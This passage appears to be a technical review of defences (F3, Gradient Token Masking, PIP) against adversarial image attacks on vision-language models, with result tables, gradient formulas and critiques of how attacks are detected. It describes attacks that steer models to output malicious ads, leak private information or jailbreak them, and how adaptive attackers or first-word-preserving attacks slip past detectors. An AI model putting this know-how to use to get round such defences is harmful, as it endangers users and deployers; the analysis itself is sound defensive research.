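| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Random resizing and padding | F3 | Recovered by F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 154.5 | 99.5 | 105.3 | 116.5 | 31% |
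| BLEU-1 | 83.6 | 66.7 | 69.0 | 73.3 | 39% |
| ROUGE-L | 61.6 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 43% |
| METEOR | 31.8 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 | 12% |
| SPICE | 25.4 | 19.0 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 19% |

F3 beats random resizing on every measure but recovers less than a third of the lost CIDEr score. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, which count shared words and word sequences, recover the most. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in the captions, recovers only 19% of its loss. The repaired captions may therefore sound more like human captions while getting much of the content wrong.

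F3 uses the first token only to determine how to change the pixels. The model then writes the entire caption from the repaired image, so the repair can help with later words too. The remaining gap could come from later words that the attack still affects, or from the noise that F3 adds. Captioning clean images after F3 would help separate these causes, but the paper doesn't include this test.

Zhang and colleagues suggest extending F3 to later tokens, particularly for captions. One difficulty is that the attacked image and its noisy copy may produce different captions, so the fifth word of one needn't correspond to the fifth word of the other. A defender could get around this by feeding the same $T$ words to the model with both images and adding up the distances:

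$$g=\nabla_{x^{\text{adv}}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\|A_t(x^{\text{adv}})-A_t(x^R)\bigr\|_2 .$$

Here $A_t$ is the attention to the image at step $t$. This method needs only one backward pass, but the model must first draft a caption, which may be wrong if the image has been attacked. Nobody seems to have tried this method.

### When the attack keeps the first word

Some attacks make the model produce a particular text, such as an advertisement for a malicious website. If that text starts with the same word as the normal answer, the attack can't be detected from that word.

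Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind PIP and F3, examine this case in *Localize and Neutralize*. They first replaced short runs of visual tokens with zeros in an attacked image for Qwen2-VL. Zeroing the tokens at most positions made little difference, but at a few positions it largely stopped the attack. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), tries to find these critical tokens in any image and set them to zero.

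An obvious way to find them is to measure how strongly each visual token affects the probability of the first response word. This works poorly when the model is already almost certain of that word. If $p_w$ is the probability of word $w$, $z_w$ is its logit, and $e_j$ is visual token $j$, the gradient for the chosen word $c$ is

$$\nabla_{e_j}\ln p_c=\sum_{w\neq c}p_w\left(\nabla_{e_j}z_c-\nabla_{e_j}z_w\right).$$

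The weights $p_w$ in this sum add up to $1-p_c$. With $p_c=0.99$, they add up to only 0.01, so the gradient is usually tiny even if the visual tokens strongly affect the logits.

GTM instead uses $h_1$, the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first word. It gives each visual token the score

$$s_j=\bigl\|\nabla_{e_j}\|h_1\|_2\bigr\|_2 ,$$

which is large if a small change to the token can noticeably change the length of $h_1$. GTM then sets the highest-scoring 5% of visual tokens to zero, about 29 of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5, and the model answers from the rest. The score comes from the same step as first-token attention, so GTM doesn't need later tokens either.

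The next table gives the average success rate of an attack called VMA across five goals, including leaking private information and making the model refuse to answer.

| Model | No defence | DiffPure | GTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.54% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 99.09% | 0.00% | 1.64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.64% | 0.00% | 1.27% |

GTM matches or nearly matches DiffPure's rates, but as with SIGN, these rates don't measure whether the answers were right. GTM is also faster, taking 3.50 seconds per response compared with 7.22 for DiffPure and 3.28 without a defence. On clean images, it lowers Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of multimodal models, from 62.3 to 56.8. Zhang and colleagues report this drop in an appendix, but write in the main text that performance hardly changes.

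Jailbreaks succeeded more often when attackers knew about GTM and applied its masking at every optimisation step. With a budget of 32/256, the success rate was 19.09%, compared with 0.91% for attackers who didn't know about GTM. With a budget of 64/256, it was 31.82%, compared with 0%.

### The first word's probability is not its attention

The GTM results are evidence against relying on the first word's probability, but the evidence is weaker than the theory suggests. In one comparison, the probability score and GTM's score each missed only 0.91% of attacks that changed the first word. When the first word stayed the same, the probability score missed 30.91% of attacks, and GTM's score still missed 24.55%.

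JPS, a jailbreak that steers the beginning of the response, succeeded 97.69% of the time without a defence, 31.54% with the probability score and 20.19% with GTM's score. The probability score therefore still identifies many of the critical tokens.

The proofs do not rule out that the attack affects which visual tokens rank highest. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model gives the first word a probability close to 1, which makes the gradient nearly zero for the clean image. They then conclude that this clean part outweighs the effect of the attack. But if both parts are tiny, the attack can still affect the ranking.

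The argument for GTM's own score assumes that the image affects later words mainly through $h_1$. But in a standard language model, later tokens don't attend to the last layer's output, which can affect them only through the word it selects. Here that word is the same with or without the attack, so the visual information must reach later words by other routes, such as lower layers or direct attention to the image. GTM's score may still be a useful indicator, but the proof doesn't establish why.

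None of these experiments measures attention. The model can produce the same first word after its attention has changed, because many combinations of attention weights and values lead to the same choice. The attention gradient that F3 uses doesn't shrink just because the model gives a word a probability near 1. It can shrink when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, though, because the derivative of the head's weight $a_m$ on a token with respect to that token's own score is $a_m(1-a_m)$, which is close to zero when $a_m$ is close to 1.

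An attack that keeps the first word may also disturb attention less when the model generates that word. The attacker maximises the probability of the whole target text, and a first word that is already nearly certain adds little to the gradient. The optimisation therefore mostly changes the image to make later words more likely. First-token attention may still shift as a side effect, but how much is an open question.

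PIP may be less exposed to this problem, because its clock question is separate from the user's question. One could test this by running PIP on attacks such as Hidden Tail, which should usually keep the first word, and on attacks with the same perturbation budget that change the first word.

### Where the response depends on the image

How useful later tokens are depends partly on when the model uses the image. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) measured attention to the image in eight models as they generated long answers to visual reasoning questions. Averaged over layers and heads, this attention peaked within the first few tens of tokens, then declined as the model attended more to its own text, so the first token is near the peak but may not be at it. Attention to the image was strongest in the middle layers, which fits PIP's use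 of layer 16 of 32 for its charts.

Researchers removed all visual tokens partway through the response to test whether the model still needed the image. The table shows the model's accuracy when the tokens were removed at each of four points.

| Test and model | Never removed | Token 50 | Token 100 | Token 200 | Token 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.56 | 27.90 | 35.49 | 45.98 | 47.54 |
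| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.30 | 64.60 | 69.89 | 71.67 | 71.95 |
| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.82 | 73.92 | 73.61 | 73.92 | 73.82 |

The largest drop in these tests was on LogicVista, where removing the image at token 50 lowered the score by almost 24 points. The model was therefore still getting important information from the image well after the first token. On HallusionBench, removing the image at the same point made no difference.

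Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the image matters little after about 200 tokens. But the later columns are partly misleading, because removing the image can't affect a response that has already ended. On HallusionBench, removal at token 200 saved only 1.3% of the prompt tokens on average, compared with 53.5% at token 50, which suggests that few responses were longer than 200 tokens. On LogicVista, removal at token 200 saved 37.5% for the 32B model, and accuracy was still 5.6 points lower.

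These tests use clean images, so they show when an attack could still act through the visual tokens, but not when attacks actually do. Removing the visual tokens also leaves in place any visual information already passed to the tokens of the question and earlier words. An attack that works through the question's tokens would be present from the first step.

Other models may depend on the image at different times. According to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), smaller models attend to the image intermittently while reasoning and most sharply when they write the final answer. For such a model, the first token is part of its reasoning, and the answer may come hundreds of tokens later. PIP would then need to make the model answer the probe question without reasoning first.

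Errors may also concentrate at particular words. Researchers often look for these words using entropy, $-\sum_w p_w\ln p_w$, which is high when many next words are plausible. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026), more than 70% of words that mark a transition in the reasoning had high entropy, and hallucinations mostly began at such words. *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to attacks. If an attack acts mainly at a few uncertain points, checking the first token is useful only if it is one of them.

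But high entropy doesn't necessarily mean the model is using the image. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares hidden states with and without the image. The hidden states changed relatively little for high-entropy words, and more for words about shapes and positions. The best place to detect an attack through attention could therefore be a word that describes the image, even if the model made its crucial wrong choice at another word.

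### One token or an average

Averaging attention over several response tokens, as DHCP does to detect hallucinations, could reduce noise and catch attacks that take effect after the first token. A running average needs no more memory than one attention tensor. The main drawback is the delay. To average over 20 tokens, a service must either hold back the first 20 or show them before the check is complete. For PIP, the service must also generate a longer answer to the probe question.

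A simple model shows when averaging helps. Suppose the attack shifts one attention weight by $\delta_t$ at step $t$, and the weight also varies between images with standard deviation $\sigma$. If this variation is independent from step to step, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\delta_1}{\sigma}\ \text{for the first token}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar\delta}{\sigma}\ \text{for an average over }T\text{ tokens},$$

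where $\bar\delta$ is the average shift. With 16 tokens, averaging helps if the average shift is more than a quarter of the first token's shift. If only the first token shifts, averaging makes the ratio four times worse.

In practice, the variation isn't independent across tokens, because they all attend to the same image. If the correlation between any two tokens is 0.5, averaging 16 of them reduces the noise by only about 27%, compared with 75% if they were independent.

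Attention to the image also varies with the word being generated. In examples from *Token-level Response-visual Attention Guidance for Multimodal LLMs Knowledge Distillation* (2026), attention was concentrated on the bird when the model generated "bird", but spread across a baseball field when it generated "place". Average attention over free text therefore depends partly on the wording, which an attack can change. A classifier that uses this average might then detect an unusual caption instead of an altered image.

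Fixed text would avoid this problem. In a model that receives the image before the question, every word of "Is there a clock?" attends to the visual tokens in the same pass that produces the first answer token. Averaging the attention from those words, or giving each word's attention to the classifier separately, would add measurements without generating a longer response. The words would also be identical for every image. This wouldn't show what happens later in the answer to the user's question, but it would test, with little extra computation, whether PIP loses useful information by measuring only one token.
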